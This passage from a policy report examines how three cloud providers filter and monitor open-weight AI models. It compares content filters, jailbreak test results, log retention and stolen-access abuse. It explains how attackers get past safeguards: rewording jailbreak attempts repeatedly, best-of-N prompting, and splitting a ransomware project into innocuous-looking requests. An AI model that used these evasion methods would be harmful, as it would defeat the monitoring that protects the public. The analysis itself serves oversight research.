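A small group could afford the service. Microsoft gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can run on one A100 chip at $3.95 an hour. However, customers have to register for the preview, so Microsoft has some chance to turn people away.

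Microsoft has advised customers on filling such gaps. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces a white paper from Microsoft and Nvidia that offers businesses a shared list of risks, along with evaluations and controls. This advice helps careful customers protect themselves, but malicious customers can ignore it.

### Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon Bedrock does not apply a content filter to requests unless the customer has set one up. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* describes the company's filter, Bedrock Guardrails, as "configurable content safeguards". Customers can filter hate speech, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, with a separate threshold for each.

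Amazon's misconduct filter might well block the ransomware request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* shows the filter, at its highest setting, catching a request for instructions on breaking into a company's network. The filter therefore covers at least some hacking, which Microsoft's four categories do not. But Amazon's customers have to turn it on, and they can apply it only to prompts or only to answers, or set it to report harmful text without blocking it.

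Amazon has made it easier for a customer's administrators to impose a filter on their colleagues. Since April 2025, they have been able to write an access rule that makes Bedrock reject any request that does not use the required guardrail. A year later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) announced that a central security team can enforce one guardrail across all of an organisation's accounts. AWS warns that a wrong identifier in the policy can leave the safeguards unenforced and make the models unusable.

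These rules protect an organisation from its own staff and software, but not the public from a malicious customer. Someone who opens an AWS account to write ransomware administers that account and can leave Guardrails off.

Guardrails can also check text from a model that runs outside Bedrock, including one on a rented Amazon server. The customer's software has to send each prompt or answer to Guardrails and then act on the result.

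### Model Armor and Llama Guard

Google's closest equivalent is Model Armor, which Google Cloud sells as an extra. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* lists one filter for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit text and dangerous content, and others for child abuse material, jailbreaks, malicious links and sensitive data. Customers set the confidence level that triggers a filter and choose whether Model Armor blocks the text or only reports it.

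Google has built its Model Armor filter into its AI platform mainly for its own models. Once a customer has configured it, the filter intercepts prompts to Gemini and the model's answers, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. A customer who uses a managed DeepSeek model can send the text to Model Armor through a separate interface, but Google Cloud says the filter then only reports violations, and the customer's own software has to block the text.

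Google's customers can also set minimum filter levels, called floor settings, for Gemini. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, an individual project can override or disable the settings it inherits, which makes them easier to bypass than Amazon's enforcement across accounts.

Llama Guard is a separate model from Meta that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Google Cloud's *Fully-managed Llama models* says that the managed Llama 4 service does not use Llama Guard, "unlike previous versions". Google Cloud last updated that page on 4 September 2025 and may have changed the service since then.

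Customers can still deploy Llama Guard from Model Garden and send it each prompt and answer. But Llama Guard can take only 128,000 tokens at a time, fewer than Llama 4 can, and only one image, which has to come at the start of the prompt. Google Cloud allows up to three images in a request to Llama 4 Maverick, so the filter cannot check every request the model accepts.

The table shows what happens if the customer changes nothing. The dates refer to the companies' documentation or announcements.

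| Route | Filter on by default | What the customer can add | What the customer can weaken | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, sold directly | Four categories at medium, plus jailbreak and copyright checks | Stricter thresholds and other checks | Thresholds freely; switching off needs approval | 2026 |
| Microsoft, older serverless endpoints | Four categories at medium, through one API only | Content Safety, when using another API | Can switch the filter off | 2026, classic portal |
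| Microsoft, through Fireworks | Microsoft's default filter | Another configuration | Can replace the default | May 2026 |
| Microsoft, managed compute | None | Content Safety | Nothing to weaken | Preview, from June 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, managed API | None | Guardrails | Everything, unless an administrator enforces a guardrail | April 2026 |
| Amazon, rented servers | None | Guardrails | Everything | April 2025 |
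| Google, managed Llama 4 | No Llama Guard | Llama Guard or Model Armor | Everything the customer added | September 2025 |
| Google, other managed open models | None documented | Model Armor, as a detector | Everything the customer added | 2026 |
| Google, self-deployment | None documented | Llama Guard or Model Armor | Everything the customer added | 2026 |

### Severe risks that the filters miss

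The three companies' safety frameworks mainly concern weapons, large cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control over an AI system. Their filters match these frameworks poorly because the companies designed the filters to stop a business's chatbot from producing offensive or embarrassing text.

Weapons are the best covered. Microsoft includes weapons and terrorism in its violence category, which is on by default, but it defines violent terms as safe in scientific, medical or similar professional contexts. That exception makes sense for a textbook on gunshot wounds. But someone who wanted to grow a dangerous virus would ask about cell cultures and incubation temperatures in much the same language as a vaccine researcher, so a violence classifier might not detect the request.

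Microsoft's default filter has no category for cyberattacks. Amazon's misconduct filter covers some of them, and Google's filter for dangerous content may too, but customers have to switch these filters on. A host could define a narrower category. *CircleGuardBench*, a set of tests for moderation models, has 17 categories, including separate ones for cybercrime and weapon-building. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 is narrower still, since it targets a single technique.

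Automated AI research is much harder to filter. A request to make a training program run faster looks the same from a student as from a company automating its whole laboratory. The danger Amazon describes in its framework comes from the amount of work a model can do without people, which a classifier can't detect from a single prompt. A host could learn more from the volume and pattern of a customer's use.

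Loss of control is difficult for another reason, since the user may not have asked for anything harmful. Microsoft's closest tool is Task Adherence, which checks whether an agent's actions match the user's instructions. It is still in preview and is not on Microsoft's list of default checks for text models. It also gives no protection if the user has told the agent to attack someone, because the agent is then following instructions.

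| Severe risk | Microsoft's default filter | Bedrock Guardrails, if the customer sets it up | Model Armor, if the customer sets it up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Partly, under violence | Partly, under violence and misconduct | Partly, under dangerous content |
| Cyberattacks | No category | Partly, under misconduct | Perhaps, under dangerous content |
| Automated AI research | No category | No category | No category |
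| Loss of control | Not by default | No category | No category |

### How well the filters work

The most relevant test compared DeepSeek R1 on Azure with and without Microsoft's filters. PointGuard AI's *PointGuard Labs Report* gives the share of tests the model failed in each category.

| Type of test | Failures without filters | Failures with filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5% |
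| Toxic text | 14.8% | 4% |
| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10% |
| Malware | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Viruses | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The filters stopped most jailbreaks and toxic answers but made almost no difference to malware, as one would expect from Microsoft's categories. A plain request for malware falls outside the four kinds of harm and lacks the recognisable features of a jailbreak, such as an instruction to ignore earlier rules, so the ransomware customer would probably have succeeded.

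PointGuard AI sells AI security products, so it gains when a cloud's own protection looks inadequate. Its summary does not include the number of prompts. The company writes that the filters reduced failures from prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead the model, but it reports a failure rate of 57.1 per cent with filters and 40 per cent without. It may have swapped the two numbers. A similar mistake in the malware results would not change the conclusion, because the model failed more than nine times in ten with or without filters.

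Other tests make the filters look much better. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* compared the filters of all three clouds at their standard settings. Wavestone, a consultancy, used a public set of prompts, of which about a third were malicious and the rest legitimate, including some deliberately ambiguous ones. It scored each filter with the F1 measure, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

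F1 = 2 × correct blocks ÷ (2 × correct blocks + false alarms + missed attacks)

All three filters scored above 80 per cent. Microsoft's Content Safety never blocked a legitimate prompt, while Bedrock Guardrails caught more malicious prompts than the other two. A filter with no false alarms scores 80 per cent if it catches two-thirds of the malicious prompts, so Content Safety could have missed almost a third of them.

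In a second test, Wavestone used an automated tool to send jailbreaks and other attacks, and the three filters blocked between 95 and 97 per cent of them. These rates are good for a business that wants to keep its chatbot from misbehaving, but less reassuring against a determined attacker, who can keep rewording the request. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts, or within 23 if the chance were 3 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one version will often catch a similar one, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

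Wavestone probably got better results than PointGuard AI because its test was easier. Its attacks used known tricks and concentrated on harmful content and breaches of privacy, which the filters were designed to catch. Neither company measured how often the filters stopped a plainly worded request for help with a biological weapon.

AWS advertises that Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. That figure is a maximum, and AWS gives neither the test set nor the rate of false alarms with it. The false-alarm rate matters because a filter that blocked everything would catch all harmful content but be useless. In Wavestone's test, two filters from other suppliers marked every prompt as malicious.

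The security company Palo Alto Networks compared the filters on several AI platforms and found that they often misclassified code-review requests as attacks and missed some real attacks that used role-play or indirect wording. When a malicious prompt got past the filter on prompts and the model wrote something harmful, the filter on answers sometimes missed it too.

Palo Alto Networks also found that filters on answers raised few false alarms, and attributed this largely to the models' own safety training. When a model refuses a harmful request, the filter has nothing to block. The filter has more to block if the model seldom refuses, so a filter that works well enough with one model may be inadequate with another.

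### Adjustable filters and a fixed minimum

Business customers have good reasons to want filters they can adjust. A suicide helpline needs a model that can discuss self-harm, and a security team may need one that can explain malware found on its network. If Microsoft or Amazon blocked every such request, these customers would move to another host or run the weights themselves.

But a cloud company can let customers adjust most of a filter while keeping a minimum that they can't turn off. Google Cloud already does this for Gemini. Customers can adjust the thresholds for hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, but they can't configure a separate layer that covers child sexual abuse material and the reproduction of copyrighted text. Google could add help with biological or chemical weapons to that layer and extend it to the open-weight models it runs for others.

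Amazon has also built much of the technology it would need to impose a narrow guardrail on all its customers. A customer's central team can already impose a guardrail on its staff in much the same way. If Amazon imposed one, customers could still add stricter guardrails.

Some customers, such as a laboratory that develops treatments for nerve agents, would need an exception even from a narrow minimum filter. Microsoft's approval process for switching off its filters already offers a model for handling such exceptions. The hosting company would check who the customer is and why they need the exception, and everyone else would keep the filter.

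False alarms are a stronger objection than the need for adjustable settings, because requests for help with mass-casualty weapons are extremely rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks such help, and a filter catches 95 per cent of these requests but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. For every 100,000 requests, it would block about one dangerous request and 1,000 harmless ones. The same filter would look excellent on a test set like Wavestone's, where a third of the prompts are malicious, because about 98 per cent of the prompts it blocked would be malicious.

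A host could reduce the false alarms with a second check. Google Cloud suggests that customers use a small Gemini model to judge whether a prompt or answer is safe, and warns that this adds cost and delay. If the host ran such a check only on the roughly 1,000 requests that the first filter flagged, almost no customers would notice a delay. If the second check was wrong about 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about ten false alarms would remain in 100,000 requests. That estimate is optimistic, because a request that confuses one classifier is more likely to confuse another.

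Cyberattacks would be harder to include in the minimum. Defenders and attackers both look for software flaws and write code to prove they are real, so a filter that stops attackers will also stop some harmless work, as Anthropic's does. A host could begin by blocking requests that few defenders make, such as for complete ransomware with a payment page, and allow ambiguous work on software flaws only for customers it has approved.

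A filter also costs money to run. Wavestone gives prices of $0.10 per million tokens for Model Armor, $0.15 per million characters for Bedrock Guardrails and $0.38 per million characters for Content Safety. At about four characters to a token, the last two come to about $0.60 and $1.52 per million tokens. Content Safety would add about two-thirds to the $2.30 that Microsoft charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro's input. But these are retail prices, and Microsoft's own costs are presumably lower.

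A fixed minimum level of filtering could cover every managed API and Microsoft's managed compute, where Microsoft runs the serving software. It would be hard to apply to a plain rented server, where the customer installs the software and the cloud company has no obvious place to put a filter.

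## Terms of use, logging and review of traffic

Amazon and Google do not filter requests to most hosted open-weight models by default, so a customer who asks one for ransomware may well get it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all prohibit such uses in their customer contracts, which cover the open-weight models they host, and they can monitor traffic for violations. Microsoft does monitor traffic to the open-weight models it sells directly, but Amazon and Google store prompts and answers mainly for closed models.

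The companies changed these rules repeatedly in 2026. Between June and October, for example, Amazon twice changed who could read customers' traffic to Anthropic's strongest models.

### What customers agree to

AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) forbids certain uses of its AI services, which it says include third-party models. A customer therefore may not use Kimi K3 for deliberate deception, unlawful tracking, child abuse, or harm to individuals or groups. Customers also may not trick a model into breaking AWS's rules, or let it perform a lethal function in a weapon without human control. The policy does not list biological weapons or hacking separately, so AWS would have to treat them as harm to people or rely on its general Acceptable Use Policy, which also applies.

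This policy covers more models than Amazon's safety framework because it applies regardless of who developed the model. But it only commits customers to using the models acceptably, and doesn't include the commitment to testing that Amazon makes in the framework.

Microsoft and Google have similar rules. In documentation from June 2026, Microsoft permits any use of the models it sells that complies with its Product Terms and Code of Conduct. Google applies an Acceptable Use Policy and a separate Prohibited Use Policy to its generative AI services.

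The developer's own rules may also apply, depending on the licence and on who sells the model. According to a June 2026 copy of AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells Claude on Bedrock, and customers accept its full commercial terms. They must follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity. Anthropic can suspend a customer who breaks the policy.

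AWS itself sells the DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and gpt-oss models, which it calls "Third-Party Content". For most of them, it adds only a link to the licence the developer published with the weights. DeepSeek's licence for R1 does not restrict what people use the model for. OpenAI's terms for gpt-oss include a usage policy as well as a licence. ConductAtlas' *Bedrock third-party model terms apply* quotes the AWS Service Terms of 1 October 2026, under which customers accept a model's terms by using it.

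AWS's extra terms for Mistral's models mostly protect Mistral. AWS may tell Mistral who the customer is and how much they use the models, but not what the customer writes. Mistral limits its liability for its open-source models to one month of the customer's payments or €1,000, whichever is lower.

Microsoft states more of the developers' conditions in its own contract. In a June 2026 copy of its model-specific terms, Microsoft forbids customers to use Llama for activities that risk death or bodily harm, including work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Meta can enforce this ban directly, although it is not a party to the contract. It would struggle to do so, because it cannot see the prompts and would have to learn of a breach from Microsoft, the customer or the press.

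The same terms include conditions from xAI (which makes the Grok models), Mistral and Black Forest Labs (which makes image generators), but Microsoft lists none from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. The strictest conditions are from Black Forest Labs, which requires customers who build apps on its models to filter or review the images for unlawful content and monitor the apps' users for abuse. A model developer can therefore require monitoring by contract, although Black Forest Labs requires it of the customer and not of Microsoft.

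The contracts also place responsibility for a model's output on the customer. AWS says that customers and their end users are responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken" on the basis of its AI services. Microsoft's customers must cover Meta's losses if someone sues Meta over the customers' use of Llama. These clauses determine which of the companies that agreed to them pays. They generally do not stop a victim of an attack from suing the cloud company, because the victim never agreed to them.

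### Amazon's monitoring

AWS used to promise that nobody would read customers' traffic on Bedrock. In a 2024 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS described its checks as fully automated, with classifiers that it "may" run on third-party models as well as its own Titan models.

ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the AWS Service Terms before and after a change on 1 June 2026. The new version lets AWS store Bedrock inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect breaches of its own rules or a model provider's. The old version mentioned automated detection but not storage.

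Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 eight days later. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that to use it on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With earlier Claude models, the data had stayed inside AWS. In its documentation from June, AWS also said that some models required this sharing.

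By 23 October, AWS had taken over the reviewing. In a copy from that date, AWS's *Data retention* says that Bedrock does not share content with model providers and that AWS staff review content "only for models whose provider requires human review".

Each customer chooses the most retention they will allow, from none at all up to human review, and Bedrock rejects requests to any model that requires more. If a model requires no retention, AWS stores nothing for it, even when the customer allows more. So if a company accepts human review in order to use Fable 5, its traffic with Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model that requires no retention, is still not stored or reviewed.

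The 4 November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models that require traffic to be stored. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. For OpenAI's models, it keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. It exempts four OpenAI models by name, all open-weight: the two gpt-oss models and two versions called gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers use to classify harmful text.

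DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and Llama are not on the list, which AWS describes as complete. A customer can therefore use Kimi K3 on Bedrock without AWS storing the prompts or answers, unless an image triggers AWS's check for child abuse material.

AWS can still run a classifier on each Kimi prompt as it arrives and then discard the text. It says Bedrock "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms", but doesn't specify which models it checks, what it looks for or how often. Such checks could catch a customer who openly asks for ransomware. They would be much less likely to catch one who asks for a program that searches for files, then for one that encrypts them, and a week later for a page that accepts payments. Each request is ordinary programming, and only someone who can see all three would suspect a crime.

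*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in a copy from October 2026, explains Anthropic's reason for requiring data retention with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

If an account sends hundreds of nearly identical prompts and one succeeds, a classifier that checks each prompt separately could miss the successful one, but the repetition is easy to spot in a log. Anthropic adds that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

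A company that keeps no logs also has less to contribute to the information-sharing in the White House commitments. Without stored prompts, Amazon could still count how often a classifier flagged Kimi's users, but it could not study how those users bypassed the safeguards.

Amazon documents even less monitoring on SageMaker, which lets customers run models on rented machines. The AWS Service Terms of 11 May 2026 provide for automated abuse detection on SageMaker when a customer deploys a model made with Nova Forge, which customises Amazon's own Nova models. The SageMaker terms include no similar clause for DeepSeek or Llama models.

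### Google's "Advanced AI" list

Google sorts models into three groups with different rules, according to the 23 November 2026 version of Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page.

Google runs automated classifiers for its ordinary Gemini models. If they detect something suspicious, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google Cloud, typically large businesses, are exempt from this logging by default.

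The second group, "Google Frontier Models", contains only the version of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity work. Google may log all prompts to this model and its responses for up to 30 days.

Google applies its strictest rules only to third-party models it designates "Advanced AI". It keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs. Before anyone can use such a model, a person with authority to bind the customer must accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum.

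In August 2026, Google Cloud's list of designated models contained only Anthropic models: all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and newer Opus and Sonnet models when customers used them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is for approved security work. By November, Google had added four OpenAI model families, Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google says no other OpenAI model on its platform is Advanced AI. This excludes gpt-oss, which Google sells as a managed API. No open-weight model from any developer is on the list.

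These models also do not clearly belong to either of the other groups, both of which Google describes as covering its own models. In security documentation from 30 October 2026, Google Cloud says that it turns prompt logging off by default for managed open models, in line with its zero-data-retention policy. Google may still run classifiers on prompts to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, since its use policies apply to generative AI services in general. But Google does not say that it runs them, and by default it would not keep the prompts they flagged.

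### Microsoft's monitoring

Whether Microsoft monitors a model depends on who sells it. Microsoft monitors Azure Direct Models, its name for the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's. It expanded its data and privacy page from OpenAI's models to all Azure Direct Models on 3 October 2025, according to the change log in a May 2026 copy of the page.

Software looks for repeated content or behaviour that suggests a customer is breaking the rules. When it finds some, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. Another AI model usually reviews the sample first, without storing the text, and Microsoft employees examine it if necessary. Microsoft does store text for human review, but the reviewers can see it only if the system has flagged it or it is part of a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers also work there.

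This system covers DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro because Microsoft sells them directly. However, Microsoft says its practices may differ for models in preview, so a newly listed model might not get full monitoring at first.

Customers can ask Microsoft to stop storing their text and showing it to employees. The limits on who can apply are the same as for switching off the content filter. Automated review may continue even after Microsoft agrees, and Microsoft may set stricter conditions for "some advanced Models".

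On 3 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) called the Azure Direct group "First-party", although companies such as OpenAI developed many of the models in it. Microsoft's product staff are evidently willing to treat another company's model as Microsoft's own once Microsoft sells it. But the label does not bring those models under Microsoft's safety framework, which governs only first-party "development".

In an April 2026 note on safety evaluations, Microsoft writes that it has evaluated the models it sells directly against its Responsible AI standards, but the note does not describe the tests. Microsoft calls all other models "Non-Microsoft Products" and says it has not evaluated them, giving models from Anthropic, Hugging Face and Fireworks AI as examples. The abuse monitoring it describes for Azure Direct Models does not cover these partner models.

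Microsoft leaves the processing of Claude customers' data to Anthropic, according to an April 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation. Anthropic also hosts the models and sets the retention rules, according to a May 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum. No developer has this role for Kimi K3 when it is offered through Fireworks. Fireworks may itself monitor the traffic, but Microsoft's published monitoring rules do not cover the service.

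They also do not cover managed compute. Microsoft says in documentation from June 2026 that customers manage the machines running those models, and customers may expect privacy there. They have less reason to expect it in the newer version of managed compute, where Microsoft runs most of the software.

### OpenAI's open and closed models compared

OpenAI makes both closed and open-weight models, and all three clouds sell both kinds. Comparing its open-weight gpt-oss models with its closed models on the same cloud therefore keeps the developer and host the same, while only the availability of the weights and the models' ability differ.

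| Cloud | Models | What the cloud stores for abuse monitoring by default | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Nothing | November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | October 2026 |
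| Amazon Bedrock | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen, Llama | Nothing | November 2026 |
| Google | OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All traffic, up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Google | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Nothing | October 2026 |
| Google | Claude Fable and Mythos | All traffic, up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Google | Ordinary Gemini models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | November 2026 |
| Google | DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen, Llama | Nothing | October 2026 |
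| Microsoft | OpenAI's closed models | Samples of suspicious traffic | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Kimi, sold directly | Samples of suspicious traffic | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Open-weight models through Fireworks | No monitoring by Microsoft documented | April 2026 |
| All three | Self-deployed open-weight models | No monitoring documented | 2026 |

On Amazon's and Google's clouds, traffic to OpenAI's closed models is recorded, but traffic to gpt-oss is not. OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss applies on Bedrock, but AWS keeps no prompts that could be used to check whether customers follow it. On Microsoft's cloud, the same monitoring applies to OpenAI's closed models and gpt-oss.

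### Why closed models get more monitoring

One explanation is that the developers of closed models insist on it. A cloud company can't sell Claude without Anthropic's agreement, so Anthropic can set conditions. OpenAI has the same power over its closed models, but gave it up for gpt-oss by publishing the weights under a permissive licence.

AWS says that some model providers require it to conduct human review "as a condition of access to their models". Google tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic "as required by Anthropic". Model providers also have a say in exceptions. AWS and the model's provider consider requests for zero retention together, and Google says that a customer needs the provider's approval for an exemption from the Advanced AI rules.

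The other explanation is that the monitored models are more dangerous. Anthropic gives this explanation in *Covered Models*, which it updated in November 2026 after releasing Fable 5.2. Anthropic requires retention only for models that cross a capability threshold, such as a large step up in hacking or scientific reasoning, and says these policies "follow the model" to every cloud. AWS stores nothing for Opus 4.8, which is also a closed Anthropic model, so a developer's power to demand monitoring cannot by itself explain which models are monitored. Google's rules for the cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 support the same conclusion, since no outside developer could have demanded them.

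The comparison with gpt-oss doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, because gpt-oss is also weaker than OpenAI's best closed models. Better evidence comes from weak models whose developers can make demands, or strong models whose developers can't.

AWS keeps flagged traffic for every closed OpenAI model, however capable it is, so even a small and fairly harmless one gets more monitoring than Kimi K3, which attempted every cyberattack in the government tests. Google may log suspicious prompts to its smallest Gemini models but turns logging off for DeepSeek's latest model. If danger were the main reason for monitoring, both companies would monitor the Kimi and DeepSeek models more closely than the small closed ones.

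One defence of the second explanation is that open-weight models have not yet reached Anthropic's threshold. GLM 5.3, the best of them at hacking, only matches closed models from shortly before Fable 5. This could explain why Amazon doesn't keep all of GLM 5.3's traffic, but not why it keeps none of it, when it keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's weaker models. Amazon also hasn't published a threshold at which it would start to monitor an open-weight model.

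The two explanations are compatible if the developer chooses which models need monitoring, partly by how dangerous they are, and the cloud company follows the developer's requirements. The developer of an open-weight model is not in a position to require monitoring, so the cloud company would have to decide for itself whether to monitor. Amazon and Google have mostly left monitoring off for these models.

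A host can choose to monitor a model without its developer asking. Microsoft seems to have built its monitoring system for OpenAI's models and later applied it to the others it sells, including some whose developers had no power to ask for it. A cloud company might also think monitoring is less worthwhile for a model that a banned customer can download, but neither Amazon nor Google gives that as its reason.

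### Child abuse images

Amazon makes one check regardless of who developed the model. Bedrock automatically looks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images that customers send or models generate. If it finds any, it may block the request and return an error. AWS may then store the image and have a person review it, solely to determine whether it is such material, and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for these cases, or to another authority. AWS added the right to review the image in its Service Terms of 1 June 2026.

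This check for abuse images shows that a zero-retention policy can have exceptions. Customers accept this one because the offence is grave and the classifier rarely flags a harmless business image. Amazon could make a similar exception for help with mass-casualty weapons. However, text on that subject is harder to classify, and people can have legitimate reasons to send it to Bedrock, which is almost never true of abuse images.

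The check is also limited to images, so it does not apply to text-only models, which include many of the open-weight models on Bedrock.

### What happens to customers who break the rules

All three companies usually contact the customer before they cut off access. AWS emails the address on the account to ask how the customer uses Bedrock. It may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or does not answer. Google may also contact the customer, and can suspend or terminate access to its AI platform or to all of Google Cloud. According to an April 2026 copy of Microsoft's abuse-monitoring page, customers typically get a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. Microsoft can also slow an account down instead of closing it.

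This approach suits the most common case, in which an honest company has a user who misuses its service. A business that runs a chatbot on Llama may not know that someone is using it to write phishing emails. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, in a copy from April 2026, advises such a business to acknowledge an abuse report within 24 hours, examine its logs, look for a pattern beyond the few examples AWS has sent, and report back on what it has fixed.

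The examples are prompt ID numbers and may not include the text of the prompts. Logging on Bedrock is off by default, so a business that never turned it on may be unable to look up the prompts. If the model was open-weight, AWS has not kept the text either. AWS might then know that a classifier flagged a prompt without anyone being able to retrieve the text.

An email asking for an explanation is unlikely to deter someone who opened an account to commit a crime. The threat of suspension is a stronger deterrent, but only if the company notices the abuse and the criminal can't easily open another account.

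### Stolen access

Criminals can also use a cloud's models through someone else's account, which security companies call LLMjacking. The thief finds or buys a customer's access key and uses the models at the customer's expense. Datadog's *Azure AI models listed directly through API* describes a rule that warns Azure customers when someone lists the AI models available to an account, as a thief might do to see which models a stolen key gives access to.

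The best-known cases involved closed models. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that thieves had used stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock, and estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service and make harmful images. Microsoft said the group had also sold access to others.

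These cases don't show that criminals avoid hosted open-weight models. Closed models were considerably better in 2024, so access to them was more worth stealing. Amazon and Google also keep far fewer records for open-weight models, so they are less likely to detect abuse of them. Thieves still have a reason to steal access to open-weight models that are expensive to run, such as Kimi K3.

Stolen access also weakens the contract as a safeguard, because the thief never agreed to AWS's terms and the customer who did is the victim. Identity checks fail too, since the account belongs to a real business with a good record. Apart from the bill, one of the few signs of theft would be a sudden change in the requests sent from the account, which a company that stores no traffic would find harder to detect.

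### The case for storing nothing

Many customers chose these services because nobody would keep their text. A hospital may want a model to summarise patients' records, or a law firm to review a client's contracts. If the host never stores the text, a hacker can't steal it from the host later, an employee can't read it, and a court can't order the host to hand it over.

When AWS began to share Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic in June 2026, Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Bedrock's whole value lay in its neutrality, meaning that the model's developer never saw the customer's data. Once Anthropic could read that data, customers would have to amend their data-protection agreements, update their lists of companies that handle personal data, and find a legal basis for each use. Farris also objected that AWS had introduced the sharing at the same time as the models,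 without warning security teams.

InfoQ quotes a German user who called the rule a "deal breaker" and an American user who had patients' health data. US law let the American user share that data only with companies that had signed a particular kind of agreement, and the user had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the new rule overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had already negotiated.

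AWS answered part of this objection by taking over the review. Anthropic no longer receives the data from Bedrock, and customers deal only with the company they had already chosen to trust. But AWS still keeps the text for up to 30 days, and its staff may read some of it. European customers also still worry about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies, including both Amazon and Anthropic, hold abroad.

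Open-weight models on Bedrock appeal to these customers because AWS stores nothing. If Amazon started keeping all of Kimi's traffic, some of them would move to a host that didn't, or run the weights on their own machines. Google and Microsoft would probably gain little, since Google logs nothing for open models but offers fewer Kimi models, and Microsoft already monitors the ones it sells directly.

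The companies have developed ways to monitor traffic while storing less of it. Microsoft has an AI model review suspicious samples without keeping them. For its own frontier models, Google turns prompts into "anonymized shingles", which are short, overlapping pieces of text. Google also logs the full prompts, but a company that kept only the shingles could notice hundreds of nearly identical prompts without having a readable copy of any.

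Anthropic is introducing a third method, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026. Automated checks continue, but the stored text can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. A criminal could delete evidence stored this way, so Anthropic offers the method only to organisations that it or the cloud company has approved. Until the method is available, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, an option that lasts until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock.

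Amazon could also treat open-weight models as it treats OpenAI's closed ones, and keep only flagged traffic. If a classifier flagged 1 per cent of a hospital's requests, AWS would store only those, for up to 30 days. Some hospitals could not accept even that, but AWS already lets eligible customers ask for no retention at all on OpenAI's models, and it could offer the same exemption for Kimi.

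## Laws and other pledges that mention hosts

Amazon and Google could start storing suspicious requests to Kimi or DeepSeek immediately, but no pledge clearly obliges them to, though a law could. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and members of the US Congress have proposed three more. The laws already passed place nearly all their duties on the company that trained a model, so a cloud company that sells someone else's model unchanged has very few duties under them.

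In April 2024, a month before the Seoul commitments, Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed voluntary child-safety principles that include a promise about hosting third-party models.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. DeepSeek R1 is a general-purpose model, and a chatbot that a bank builds on R1 is a system. The rules for systems impose duties on several kinds of company, including importers and distributors. The rules for general-purpose models "only regulate the 'provider'", according to the European Commission's help desk for the Act.

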